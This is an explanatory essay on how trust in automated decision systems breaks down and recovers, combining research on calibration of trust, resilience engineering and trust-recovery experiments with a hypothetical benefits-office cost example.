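# Recovering from a breakdown of trust in automated decision systems: what resilience engineering offers

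## What does it mean for trust in an automated decision system to break down?

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about cases or actions, together with the people and procedures around it. Examples include the systems governments use to assess benefit claims, the systems banks use to flag suspect payments, and aircraft autopilots. The software can be quite simple. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains which federal systems must follow the country's rules for automated decisions, covers hand-written rules as well as machine learning. It applies to programs that decide alone and to those that only give an official a score or a summary of the file. It does not cover software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because such software replaces nobody's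 judgement.

Few people who work with an automated decision system, or live with its decisions, fully understand it, so they have to rely largely on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions researchers still use, describes trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help an individual achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. This attitude of the user is distinct from the system's trustworthiness, which depends on how well the system performs and how far its purpose and conduct deserve trust.

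Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust the automation but lack the time to switch it on, or feel confident enough in their own skill to do without it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI, that someone may also distrust a system but have to rely on it. This is roughly the position of a person claiming benefits. Hoffman, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains*, mention a study in which expert weather forecasters were asked whether they trusted their technology. Many immediately answered "Never!", though their work depended on it.

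Lee and See sort people's reasons for trusting automation into performance (what it does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A claimant who accepts that the software gets the sums right may still object that the government bought it to cut spending, and making the software more accurate would not answer that objection.

### Misuse and disuse

Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already defined in *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Even a conscientious official who approves whatever the screen recommends is misusing the system in this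 sense if its recommendations are poor. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

Lee and See give cases of both too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the plane. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

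Trust in an automated decision system has broken down when people persistently rely on it more or less than they should, or refuse to keep cooperating with it. The system can get worse without people's trust changing, as happened aboard the *Royal Majesty*, where the equipment failed but the crew trusted it as much as before. Trust can also stay low after the system improves, as when engineers repair a fault but users remember it and still avoid the system.

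Such mismatches can last because how much people rely on a system affects what they see of it. Lee and See point out that people who distrust a system tend not to use it, and so learn little about what it can now do. People who trust a system highly may monitor it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In both cases, people miss the evidence that would correct their level of trust. This is one proposed explanation for why, in some experiments, trust did not fully return after the automation improved.

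### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a benefits office uses software to decide 2,000 claims a day. Each wrong decision costs 100 units, whether the software refuses an eligible claimant or pays an ineligible one. A human check costs 5 units and catches every error, and correcting an error costs nothing more.

If the software is right with probability *a* and an error costs 100, accepting a decision unchecked costs 100 × (1 − *a*) on average. Checking it costs 5, so accepting it unchecked is cheaper only if accuracy is above 95%. In general, the break-even accuracy is 1 − (cost of a check / cost of an error).

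The rule comes from weather forecasting, where it is called the "cost-loss" model. *Predictability and economic value*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces the model back to 1922. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson explain that if a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, it should be taken whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds 0.1. In the benefits office, the ratio of cost to loss is 5 to 100, so staff should check whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.05.

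Two levels of accuracy are enough to show both kinds of breakdown.

| Accuracy of the software | Staff accept every decision unchecked | Staff check every decision |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3 a claim (6,000 a day) | 5 a claim (10,000 a day) |
| 90% | 10 a claim (20,000 a day) | 5 a claim (10,000 a day) |

Suppose the office is accepting everything at 97% accuracy, and a faulty update lowers accuracy to 90%. Wrong decisions rise from 60 a day to 200. If staff don't notice and keep accepting everything, the daily cost rises from 6,000 to 20,000. Of that increase, 4,000 is due to the worse software, and the office would pay it even if staff began checking immediately. The other 10,000, or 5 a claim, is due to staff continuing to trust the software when its accuracy no longer justifies it.

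Now suppose staff do find out and start checking every claim, and engineers later bring accuracy back to 97%. If staff keep checking every claim, the office spends 10,000 a day when 6,000 would be enough. That wastes 2 per claim even though the software is no longer faulty.

A day of misuse wastes as much as two and a half days of disuse, and this affects how one should judge people who are slow to come back. Staff who are unsure whether the repair has worked face an expected cost of 3 + 7*p* if they accept the system's decisions, where *p* is the probability that accuracy is still 90%. Checking costs 5 whether or not the repair has worked. Checking therefore has the lower expected cost as long as *p* is above two sevenths, or about 29%. An official who keeps checking for a fortnight after the engineers announce a fix may be behaving sensibly. The caution becomes disuse when good evidence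 of the repair has come in and the official does not act on it.

People will not necessarily lose trust at 95% reliability. Lee and See collect estimates of the reliability below which trust falls rapidly, and these range from 90% down to 60%, depending on the task. They conclude that no single level produces distrust, since timing, consequences and prior expectations all matter. The estimates come from tasks where errors have different consequences, and they do not transfer to a benefits office. Still, it would be rash to assume that staff will stop trusting the software at the point where they should.

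### Where the simple calculation falls short

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of claim the software handles poorly. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 daily claims are simple and the software gets 99% of them right, while the other 200 are complicated and it gets only 79% right. Overall accuracy is still 97%, and accepting everything still costs 6,000 a day. But an office that knew how accuracy differed between the two groups could accept the simple claims, check the complicated ones and pay 2,800. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between the parts of a system in this way. Staff whose trust matches the average can trust the software far too much on the complicated claims, which most need their attention.

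Recent research often sets a stricter standard and looks at one output at a time. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, proposes measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Staff who accept everything from a system that is right 97% of the time score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second, even though accepting everything is the cheaper of the two blanket policies. Sixty people a day still get a wrong decision. Whether this reliance is appropriate depends on whether one judges the policy or the individual case, and a public body has to answer for both.

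The calculation also assumes a perfect checker. If checks catch only half of the errors, each check prevents half as much loss, and the break-even accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, so checking every claim at 90% accuracy would save nothing. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies the same expected-value reasoning to the choice between a person and a machine for detecting failures, so it requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, as well as the costs and the prior probability of a failure. Comparing the machine with an ideal human makes disuse look wiser than it is.

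Reliance on an automated system also depends on who bears the losses from its errors. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or put effort into working the problem out, and shows that this person may rationally accept the answer even when their own judgement is more accurate. An office can face a similar choice. If an error causes a loss of 100 units, of which the office bears 20 and the claimant 80, the accuracy at which the office breaks even by accepting every output drops to 75%. At 90% accuracy, the office saves money by accepting everything, while the people it serves lose heavily. This looks like overtrust from outside, but the officials may have an accurate view of the software. Showing them better evidence of its faults would then change little, whereas making the office bear more of the loss might change what they do. The *Royal Majesty*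 case was different because the crew were on the ship and so were exposed to the consequences themselves.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a more basic objection. Judging whether trust matches trustworthiness requires knowing which outputs were correct, with a fixed benchmark and with goals and options settled beforehand. They accept that calibration is useful for problems that meet these conditions, but argue that researchers have applied it well beyond them. The invented office meets the conditions by assumption, but a real one meets them only in part. Payroll records can show whether a claimant earned more than the limit last month. Whether two people live together as a couple may remain in dispute through an appeal, and "97% accurate" then means little more than agreement with whoever decided last. The break-even calculation works for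 questions like the one about earnings. For questions like the one about couples, an office would need to settle what counts as an error before it could say that anyone trusted the software too much.

### What counts as recovery

Recovery means that the system works reliably again and that people rely on it only as far as its performance warrants. Restoring performance mostly means fixing the software, its data and the procedures around it. Restoring trust depends on what the users and the people affected come to know and believe, and on whether they have reason to believe it. Either can be restored without the other. With these figures, the office wastes 2 a claim when only performance is restored, and loses more when only trust is.

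The level of trust before the failure may be a poor target. Suppose the repair brings accuracy back only to 94%, but a frank apology and a good briefing persuade staff to accept decisions unchecked again. A survey would show that trust had fully recovered, while the office lost 1 unit a claim, or 2,000 a day, compared with checking. The old level of trust may also have been unjustified, if nobody had measured accuracy before the failure and staff had just got used to the system. And a rebuilt system can deserve more reliance than the old one did, so returning to the earlier level would leave some of the improvement unused.

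Meywirth, Janson and Söllner (2026), in *When Trust Breaks*, take a similar view of the end point. They use 62 studies of technology and broken trust to derive a sequence of four stages: the incident, the affected person's attempt to make sense of it, the response of the party at fault, and an outcome they call recalibrated trust. Hoffman and colleagues go further and suggest that low trust can be useful, because it can signal that part of an organisation needs more resources or a different arrangement. They also ask whether people want to trust their digital systems at all, or would rather have accountability and a route to redress. A claimant whose payments stopped by mistake seems at least as likely to want accountability and redress.

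Resilience engineering is the study of how systems of people and machines keep working under expected and unexpected conditions, and the practice of designing them to do so. Drawing on this field, Hoffman and colleagues describe trust in such a system as confidence that its parts will adapt when events push it past its usual limits, which differs from believing that it will not fail.

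## How does resilience engineering think about trust?

Resilience engineering began in the early 2000s as an alternative or complement to conventional safety work, which mostly tries to reduce the number of things that go wrong. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited the field's first book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, in 2006. The word "resilience" is much older. In *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel traces it to timber, where people used it to explain why some woods could take a sudden heavy load without breaking.

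He also records how the field's definition has changed. In the 2006 book, resilience meant an organisation's ability to keep or regain a stable state, and so carry on after a major mishap or under continuous stress. By 2010 it meant the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance and so "sustain required operations under both expected and unexpected conditions". A benefits office's required operation is to pay eligible people the right amount on time. Under the later definition, an office that does this by hand for a month while its software is out of use is performing resiliently, even though it has not yet returned to its old state.

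Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, claims that a resilient organisation must also be safe, because as more things go right, fewer go wrong. That is true only if the number of cases stays the same. If the office in the earlier example doubled its intake to 4,000 claims a day at 97% accuracy, it would get 1,940 more claims right and 60 more wrong. Still, the claim reflects the field's interest in how ordinary work succeeds as well as how it fails.

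### Hollnagel's four potentials

Hollnagel divides resilience into four things an organisation must be able to do: respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. He called them abilities in 2010 and potentials in *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials* (2020).

To respond, people have to detect that something has happened, judge that it matters, know what to do and when, and have the resources to do it. After the faulty update, the benefits office would need an official with the authority to stop automatic refusals and caseworkers who still know how to decide a claim without the software. Hollnagel also asks how long an organisation can sustain its response, since many offices that could work by hand for a day could not do it for a month.

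Monitoring should rely on leading indicators, which give warning before trouble arrives. Successful appeals are a lagging indicator, because by the time an appeal succeeds, the claimant has already gone without money. The office would notice a problem much sooner from a jump in refusals the morning after an update. Hollnagel warns that organisations with a poor understanding of how they work often choose leading indicators based on spurious correlations.

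Anticipation means looking further ahead, to a new benefits law or a recession that doubles the number of claims. It is always something of a gamble, because the office may train fifty caseworkers for a surge that never comes.

Hollnagel judges learning by whether behaviour changes. If an inquiry reports on the faulty update and staff at the benefits office keep accepting every decision, the office has probably learned nothing. He also thinks organisations should study what goes well, partly because rare events are hard to learn from. In the office, that would include the caseworkers who noticed odd refusals before anyone told them to look.

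Hollnagel based his questionnaire, now called the Resilience Assessment Grid, on the four potentials, but he prescribes no fixed balance among them. A fire brigade, for instance, depends more on responding than on anticipating. He judges, without giving figures, that all organisations put some effort into responding and many into learning, that fewer keep up their monitoring, especially after a long stable period, and that very few make a serious effort to anticipate. If he is right, organisations tend to stop watching a system during the same quiet periods as its users do.

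The most advanced organisations in Hollnagel's scheme also anticipate how the world will react to their own changes, which matters a good deal for trust. An office that announces a repair should expect some caseworkers to stop checking the same day, others to ignore the announcement, and some claimants who lost money to dismiss it as an excuse.

### Woods's four meanings of resilience

People who ask for more resilience can want quite different things. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, finds four meanings in use:

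- Rebound is recovery from a shock and a return to normal. The benefits office rebounds if it reinstalls last month's software the same evening.
- Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances. Input checks that reject a garbled payroll file make the office more robust, and they work because somebody foresaw garbled files.
- Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when surprise pushes a system past its limits. An office shows it if a flood destroys a town's records and the office borrows staff from the tax authority and makes provisional payments.
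- Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting as conditions change over the years. An office has it if it could still cope with such a flood after three reorganisations and a new benefits law.

Improving one kind of resilience can weaken another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, which applies the concepts to military infrastructure, gives the example of composite power poles. They are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to replace after a storm. A benefits office makes a similar trade if it automates more kinds of claim and lays off its experienced caseworkers. The software then handles more of the irregularities its designers anticipated, but fewer people are left to handle the rest.

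The opposite of graceful extensibility is brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance when events push a system past its limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because staff see bottlenecks coming and quietly work around them. For example, a clerk who corrects bad records before the benefits software processes them might account for part of its 97% accuracy. If managers credit the software with the whole figure, they may abolish the clerk's post and lose some of that accuracy.

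An accuracy figure also comes mostly from ordinary days. Woods argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that as systems grow larger and more interconnected, their average performance improves, but large collapses make up a greater share of their failures. So a caseworker's trust can match the software's daily accuracy and still be a poor guide to how the software will perform when the law changes overnight.

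### Saturation

In 2018 Woods developed graceful extensibility into a general theory that assumes resources are always finite and change never stops. If both are true, no plan, procedure or program can cover everything that will happen, so every system sometimes needs spare capacity to adjust. Woods calls a unit saturated when current demands use up all its capacity to respond. One judges the risk of saturation by comparing the unit's remaining capacity with present and coming demands.

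Suppose the benefits office can check 500 claims a day and normally checks only the 200 complicated ones. It has room for 300 more, which is enough for a bad week. After the faulty update, however, all 2,000 daily claims need checking, and 1,500 a day join a queue. Managers must either hold these claims, which leaves people without money, or send out unchecked decisions, one in ten of which is wrong. If they hold the claims and the repair takes ten working days, the queue will reach 15,000.

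The time needed to clear the queue then depends on how much staff trust the repair. If they run the queue through the repaired software and check only the complicated claims (again a tenth of the total), they finish the 1,500 extra checks in five days. If they trust the software with new claims but check every queued claim by hand, they need 50 days. If they check every claim, new and queued, the queue keeps growing by 1,500 a day.

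The earlier argument for continuing to check after a repair depended on someone always being free to do it. In an office with no spare capacity, each check also keeps another claimant waiting, so caution has a greater downside.

Woods calls this kind of exhaustion decompensation, when disturbances mount up faster than a system can respond. He describes two other ways adaptive systems fail. Groups can work at cross-purposes, as when a fraud team meets its target by flagging more claims, which overloads the team that has to check them. Organisations can also keep using outdated approaches and explain away the evidence against them. Woods gives the example of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Before it was lost, NASA was under pressure to keep to its plans and discounted signs that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

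### Trust as something to manage

Hoffman and colleagues, including Woods and the John Lee of Lee and See, wrote their 2009 essay about computer networks under attack. Defenders close one gap and attackers find another, so people have to keep working on a network that someone may already have corrupted. They can never settle for good whether to trust it, so the essay treats "trusting" as a continuing activity that people have to maintain and sometimes actively manage.

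Trust in their sense, confidence that other units will adapt, depends on reciprocity. Woods describes reciprocity as one unit giving up some of its limited resources to help another, and trusting the other to do the same when the roles are reversed. If the claims team lends ten caseworkers to the appeals team during a crisis and gets no help in its own, it will probably keep its people next time. Hoffman and colleagues predict this retreat into cautious, independent strategies when people expect little in return. The office then saturates sooner, because each team can draw only on its own spare capacity.

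According to the essay, low trust can be a useful signal. This might apply if caseworkers started double-checking every claim from people with two jobs. A manager could treat this as disobedience, or could investigate and find that those claims need more staff or should bypass the software. The idea is plausible, but the essay gives it only a sentence and describes no case in which it worked. If caseworkers double-check in secret because they fear a reprimand, managers learn nothing from their distrust. Even when managers do notice it, distrust is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault, because it may be mistaken.

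Managing trust also involves showing people how the system works. Hoffman and colleagues argue that when workers cannot see why a technology behaves as it does, they trust or distrust it without good reason, and that people who lack an explanation will make one up. A caseworker who sees a run of refusals with no reasons given may decide that the government has ordered cuts, when the real cause is a date in the wrong format.

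The essay also lists seven kinds of trust, which it presents as only some of the possibilities. The examples from the benefits office are invented.

| Kind of trust | What the user believes about the automation | What a caseworker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust, or faith | Its actions are correct | Approve every recommendation without opening the file |
| Sceptical trust | Some of its actions may be correct | Treat each recommendation as one opinion |
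| Circumscribed trust | It is correct for now, or for certain functions | Accept its sums on earnings but not its findings on who lives with whom |
| Contingent trust | It is correct in some circumstances | Accept its decisions except in the week after an update |
| Antitrust | It will fail, frustrate people and force them into workarounds, though it may sometimes be right | Keep a private spreadsheet to redo the sums |
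| Swift trust | The user has to take it as correct because the matter is urgent | Accept its decisions to get payments out before a holiday |
| Swift antitrust | Any of its actions may be wrong, and its information will mislead | Stop using it on the day that news of wrongful refusals breaks |

A saturated office may have to fall back on swift trust, whatever its staff think of the software. The essay uses the term "antitrust" inconsistently. In one passage it means unjustified mistrust, and in another it means a sceptical assessment that can prompt people to adapt. The essay's example is the weather forecasters who answered "Never!", but nothing in it shows that they were wrong. Some antitrust may be useful for resilience. The caseworker with the private spreadsheet wastes a little time on most days, but can still work out a payment when the software goes down.

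In 2013, Hoffman and colleagues proposed "active exploration for trusting", in which users probe a system to learn its limits. A caseworker could enter invented claims with known answers, such as one from a person who changes jobs and moves house in the same week, and see where the software goes wrong. People who distrust a system can then find out whether it has improved without its mistakes harming real claimants. However, the probes cover only situations that staff think of, and Woods worries mostly about surprises that nobody has thought of.

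### Calibration or responsiveness?

Lee and See use resolution, along with calibration and functional specificity, to measure how well trust fits a system. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a caseworker's trust barely changes when a system's accuracy falls from 97% to 90%, that trust has poor resolution.

Some researchers now argue that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, rather than try to maximise or calibrate trust. Chiou and Lee (Jessica Lee, not John) develop this "relational" view in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. They say that research on trust has mostly assumed a person supervising a capable machine on a well-defined task, where the right information at the right time will fix poor performance. In more complex work, people face difficult decisions even when they have the information, and too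 much of it can tire them until they hand the work, and the feeling of responsibility, over to the machine. Chiou and Lee conclude that information meant to raise or calibrate trust will not be enough in the long run.

They want the machine to have responsivity, which they define as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations within particular goal environments. Under their five working criteria, the machine should have the resources for its task and give timely notice when it lacks them; anticipate its human partner's needs; make clear who is doing what; keep track of its context; and put shared goals ahead of its partner's local ones. Benefits software would meet part of this standard if it stopped at a claim its rules did not cover, showed the caseworker which fact caused the difficulty, and did so early enough for someone to decide the claim before payment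 was due.

The criteria are provisional. Chiou and Lee's team drew up 15 items from their own expertise, grouped them under the five headings and then searched the literature for support. The search returned 2,981 titles, and the team marked 315 for full review. They report substantial support so far, but they have not yet tested the criteria on people, and they acknowledge that no instrument exists for assessing responsivity.

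Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to how cooperative a machine is. In *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, Chiou (2016) had participants schedule staff in a simulated hospital while a computer agent ran another, and the two could share staff. In one version, each side had to request staff and the other could accept or refuse. Participants provided more staff to an agent programmed to be highly cooperative than to a less cooperative one. In another version, each side simply gave staff without negotiating, and participants gave to the more cooperative agent sooner. Staff moved more freely in this second version, and the two hospitals together treated more patients.

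That last comparison is between separate experiments with different participants, so it is weaker than the comparison between agents. In the version without negotiation, participants reciprocated more with the less cooperative agent, but this did not improve joint results. The experiments studied cooperation under changing workloads, not the recovery of trust after a machine had failed.

Defenders of calibration can reply that nobody can tell whether a process of trusting has succeeded without measuring how well trust matches capability. For example, benefits software might be right 90% of the time, give clear explanations and adapt to each caseworker's habits. Staff might like it and accept all its outputs, even though checking every claim would cost the office half as much as accepting everything. This would look like a success if judged by the quality of the working relationship.

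The calibration view has the stronger argument here. Supporters of the relational view could answer that they can judge the process by its results, as Chiou did when she counted patients treated, but results alone do not show whether trust was the problem. After the faulty update, the benefits office lost money both because the software was worse and because staff misplaced their trust. These two causes need different remedies, and only someone who knew both the software's accuracy and how far staff relied on it could separate them.

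But measuring how well trust matches the software's reliability does not improve the software. A caseworker may know exactly how often it gets complicated claims wrong and still have no way to correct it or to take a difficult case away from it in time. Responsive software would let the caseworker do both. It could also help where trust is hard to calibrate because nobody can yet say which answers are right.

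The two views are closer than the dispute suggests. John Lee co-wrote both the 2004 review on calibration and the 2009 essay on managing trust, and he supervised Chiou's doctorate. The 2004 review already says that trust guides reliance when a situation requires adaptation that procedures cannot guide. Neither side wants to maximize trust in automation, and Chiou and Lee accept that operators need the right information at the right time. A benefits office could use both approaches. It could measure whether staff rely too much on the software for claims that depend on earnings. For disputed claims about couples, it could check whether the software passed the doubtful ones to a caseworker in time.

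## Why does people's trust often fail to return when the system improves?

Trust usually returns after an isolated fault, often quickly. It returns much less reliably after a long period of poor performance, especially if that was the users' first experience of the system. For trust to return, users also have to see that the system has improved, and often they can't.

### Isolated faults

In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) studied people operating a simulated pasteurisation plant, either by hand or by using the automation. Operators' trust grew steadily while the plant ran at 75% to 80% efficiency. Faults lowered their trust, but it recovered soon afterwards.

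In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, an online study by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, participants examined simulated medical X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI, an expert or a novice. The advice was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. Trust formed, fell and recovered, both in participants' reports and in their behaviour. They trusted the expert more than the AI, and the AI more than the novice, but they forgave all three to the same extent. This is evidence against the idea that people stop trusting a machine for errors they would excuse in a person.

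Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell when the algorithm made an error but soon recovered, whether the error came early or late.

### A system that starts out poor

An experiment published in 2024 by the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University in Canada had a very different result. Its 98 participants played geologists who had to say whether an image made up of small squares was mostly blue or orange. The split was 51 to 49, and the image stayed on screen for only 1.2 seconds. An automated aid recommended an answer before each image. Participants completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50 and rated their trust every ten trials on a scale from 0 to 100.

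For 53 of the participants, the aid's accuracy rose by ten percentage points a block, from 50% (chance) to 100%. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%. Trust declined in both groups, and among people whose aid improved, it kept declining even after the aid reached 100% accuracy.

The lab then ran a second experiment with 49 people, whose aid started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that people should start using automation only once it is reasonably reliable, and suggested about 70% as a rough minimum.

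That conclusion needs some care, because a bad start was not the only difference between the groups. The lab recruited the second group separately instead of randomly assigning people to a starting level, and its members were about three years older on average. They also had 150 trials with a perfect aid, compared with 50 for the people who started at 50%. The extra trials can't fully explain the result, because trust in the second group was rising before the aid became perfect.

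### Does missing feedback explain the result?

Participants in the colour experiment never learned whether they or the aid had been right. They had only glimpsed a cloud of coloured squares, so they could only compare the aid's answer with their own, whereas a person running a plant can see how well it is running.

This comparison can be very misleading. Suppose a participant is right 75% of the time without help and treats their own answer as the truth. If the aid is right with probability *a*, and the two judge independently, they agree with probability 0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*). An aid that guesses at random agrees with the participant half the time. A perfect aid agrees 75% of the time, so it appears to be wrong on a quarter of the trials. If the participant is right only 60% of the time, an aid whose accuracy rises from 50% to 100% would appear to improve only from 50% to 60%.

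The independence assumption is too simple because participants saw the recommendation before the image. Still, the calculation fits another of the lab's findings, that the aid's reliability affected trust more when participants were more confident in their own ability. If their confidence reflected real skill, they were better able to notice the change.

A related explanation is that participants in the lab may have decided early on that the aid was useless, stopped paying attention to it and so missed its improvement. They can't have ignored it altogether, though, because their answers became more accurate as the aid did. They seem to have followed its advice at least some of the time while reporting less and less trust in it. In the second experiment, trust rose but participants' accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, even though they would have scored 100% in the last three blocks by accepting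 every recommendation.

Missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the people who started at 70% had no feedback either and their trust grew. Experiments that did provide feedback help show how much it matters. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had students classify ships with an automated adviser. After each decision, the students learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the adviser's next classification would be correct. In one experiment, the adviser's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions. In another, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 decisions, then returned to 90%. Students who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates even when the adviser was performing well again.

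Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed these two experiments and an earlier one, with 240 participants in all. On average, participants' estimates moved towards the adviser's true reliability but lagged behind and never fully reached it.

Feedback thus seems to make recovery possible but not complete. This is an inference from experiments that used different tasks and different questions, since participants were asked about reliability in the ship studies and about trust in the colour study. A direct test would give feedback to one group and withhold it from another, which none of these experiments did. Outside the laboratory, many people have no feedback they can use. Pareek et al. (2024) point out that better accuracy can help only if users detect it, and people without the relevant expertise may not be able to.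 For example, a benefits claimant may have no way of knowing that a correct decision is correct.

### How one failure can outweigh many successes

A simple rule shows how trust can take much longer to regain than to lose. Let trust run from 0 to 1, and suppose that each success closes 5% of the gap between current trust and full trust, while each failure removes 30% of current trust:

- after a success, new trust = old trust + 0.05 × (1 − old trust)
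- after a failure, new trust = 0.70 × old trust

The percentages are invented. Under this rule, one failure lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.63. After *n* successes in a row, trust is 1 − 0.37 × 0.95ⁿ, so it takes 26 successes to get back to 0.90.

Even a system that is right 97% of the time has only about a 45% chance of 26 successes in a row, so another error will probably interrupt the recovery. Over a long period, trust in that system averages 0.84, and trust in a system that is right 90% of the time averages 0.60. Someone who follows this rule can see every outcome and still have a level of trust well below the system's accuracy.

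Part of the imbalance would remain even if people gave successes and failures equal weight, because when trust is already high, a success has little room to raise it and a failure has a lot of room to lower it. Suppose each success closed 5% of the gap between current trust and 1, and each failure closed 5% of the gap between current trust and 0. A failure would then take trust from 0.90 to 0.855, and regaining the loss would take eight successes. The heavier weight on failures accounts for the other 18 of the 26 successes.

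Strickland and colleagues tested rules of this kind against people's actual estimates. Their basic version, the delta rule, is:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The version that fitted best in seven of eight experimental conditions assumes that people keep two such estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. It also assumes that they rely on the slow estimate until the two differ by more than a certain amount, and then switch to the fast one. Depending on the condition, the average learning rate was between 1% and 4% for the slow estimate and between 11% and 44% for the fast one.

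In the group whose adviser's reliability dropped to 30%, the average rates were 4% for the slow estimate and 31% for the fast one, and people switched to the fast estimate when the two were more than 0.29 apart. Suppose someone with these values starts with both estimates at 0.90. After one failure, they still put the adviser's reliability at 0.86. After a second, they switch to the fast estimate and their judgement drops to 0.43. If the adviser then succeeds once, the estimates are close enough for the person to return to the slow one, now at 0.84.

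A long bad spell has a more lasting effect because it lowers the slow estimate too. Forty decisions at 30% reliability would lower that estimate from 0.90 to about 0.42 on average, and it would then take about 56 decisions at 90% reliability to return to 0.85. In the meantime, the person's judgement could swing between the two estimates.

The model therefore accounts for both quick recovery from an isolated error and slow recovery from a long decline without giving failures extra weight. Strickland and colleagues did not test a version with separate rates for successes and failures, so people may still treat the two differently. But the result suggests that an organisation should worry more about how long a system performed badly than about its worst day.

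### Early and late errors

Researchers disagree about whether an error damages trust more when it comes early or late. Kahr and colleagues concluded that late errors are less harmful because people have had time to build trust. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found that trust fell most after severe late errors (*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*).

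Freel and colleagues showed 364 people a series of 14 images with an AI's classifications. Participants were either looking for military threats or protecting children from harmful pictures on social media. Most saw the AI make one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous, and a comparison group saw none. At the end, everyone rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 2.72 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a mild error came last.

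The size of the timing effect is uncertain. Only the military setting produced significant differences between individual conditions, and the paper does not list the difference between a severe error at the end and one at the beginning among them. When the researchers left out the people who had seen no error, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

The two studies may also conflict less than they appear to, because they measured trust differently. Freel and colleagues asked once, after the last image, when someone who had just seen an error had had no chance to recover. Kahr and colleagues followed people from case to case. The same update rule, with a starting trust of 0.70 and one error in 14 decisions, gives these results:

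| Position of the error | Trust just after the error | Trust after all 14 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Eighth decision | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Last decision | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Trust falls to its lowest point after the early error, but it ends up lower after the late one. A researcher could therefore conclude that either error did more damage, depending on when they asked people about their trust. But the rule leaves out the severity of the error, which mattered a good deal in the 2025 experiment.

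Other evidence is also divided. A 2025 student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance reports higher trust after an early error than after a late one, but no difference in how closely people followed the advice. Indiana University's project summary *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that early mistakes do more harm. When an office brings back a repaired system, staff who stop using it after an early error won't see its later successes.

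### Trust can change before reliance does

In the experiment by Kahr and colleagues, trust fell after both early and late errors, but reliance fell significantly only after early ones. We would expect this if people follow a system only while their trust is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.55, an error on the first decision in the table lowers trust to 0.49, so the person stops following the advice until three successes have brought trust back above the threshold. An error on the last decision lowers trust only to 0.59, so the person keeps following the advice.

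Counting how often staff follow a system can therefore miss a loss of trust when their trust is still above the threshold. Someone whose trust has slipped from 0.90 to 0.63 behaves the same as before, but the next failure lowers it to 0.44 and they stop using the system, which looks to a manager like an overreaction to one mistake.

How much people must trust a system before they use it depends partly on their confidence in themselves. Hutchinson and colleagues found that participants accepted more advice when they thought the automation was more reliable than their own judgement. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis, uses four pasteurisation-plant experiments to examine how trust and self-confidence relate to the use of automatic controllers. If caseworkers spend three months deciding claims by hand while engineers repair the software, they may become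 better at it and more confident. They would then need to trust the software more than before to start using it again, even if they no longer distrusted it because of the old failure.

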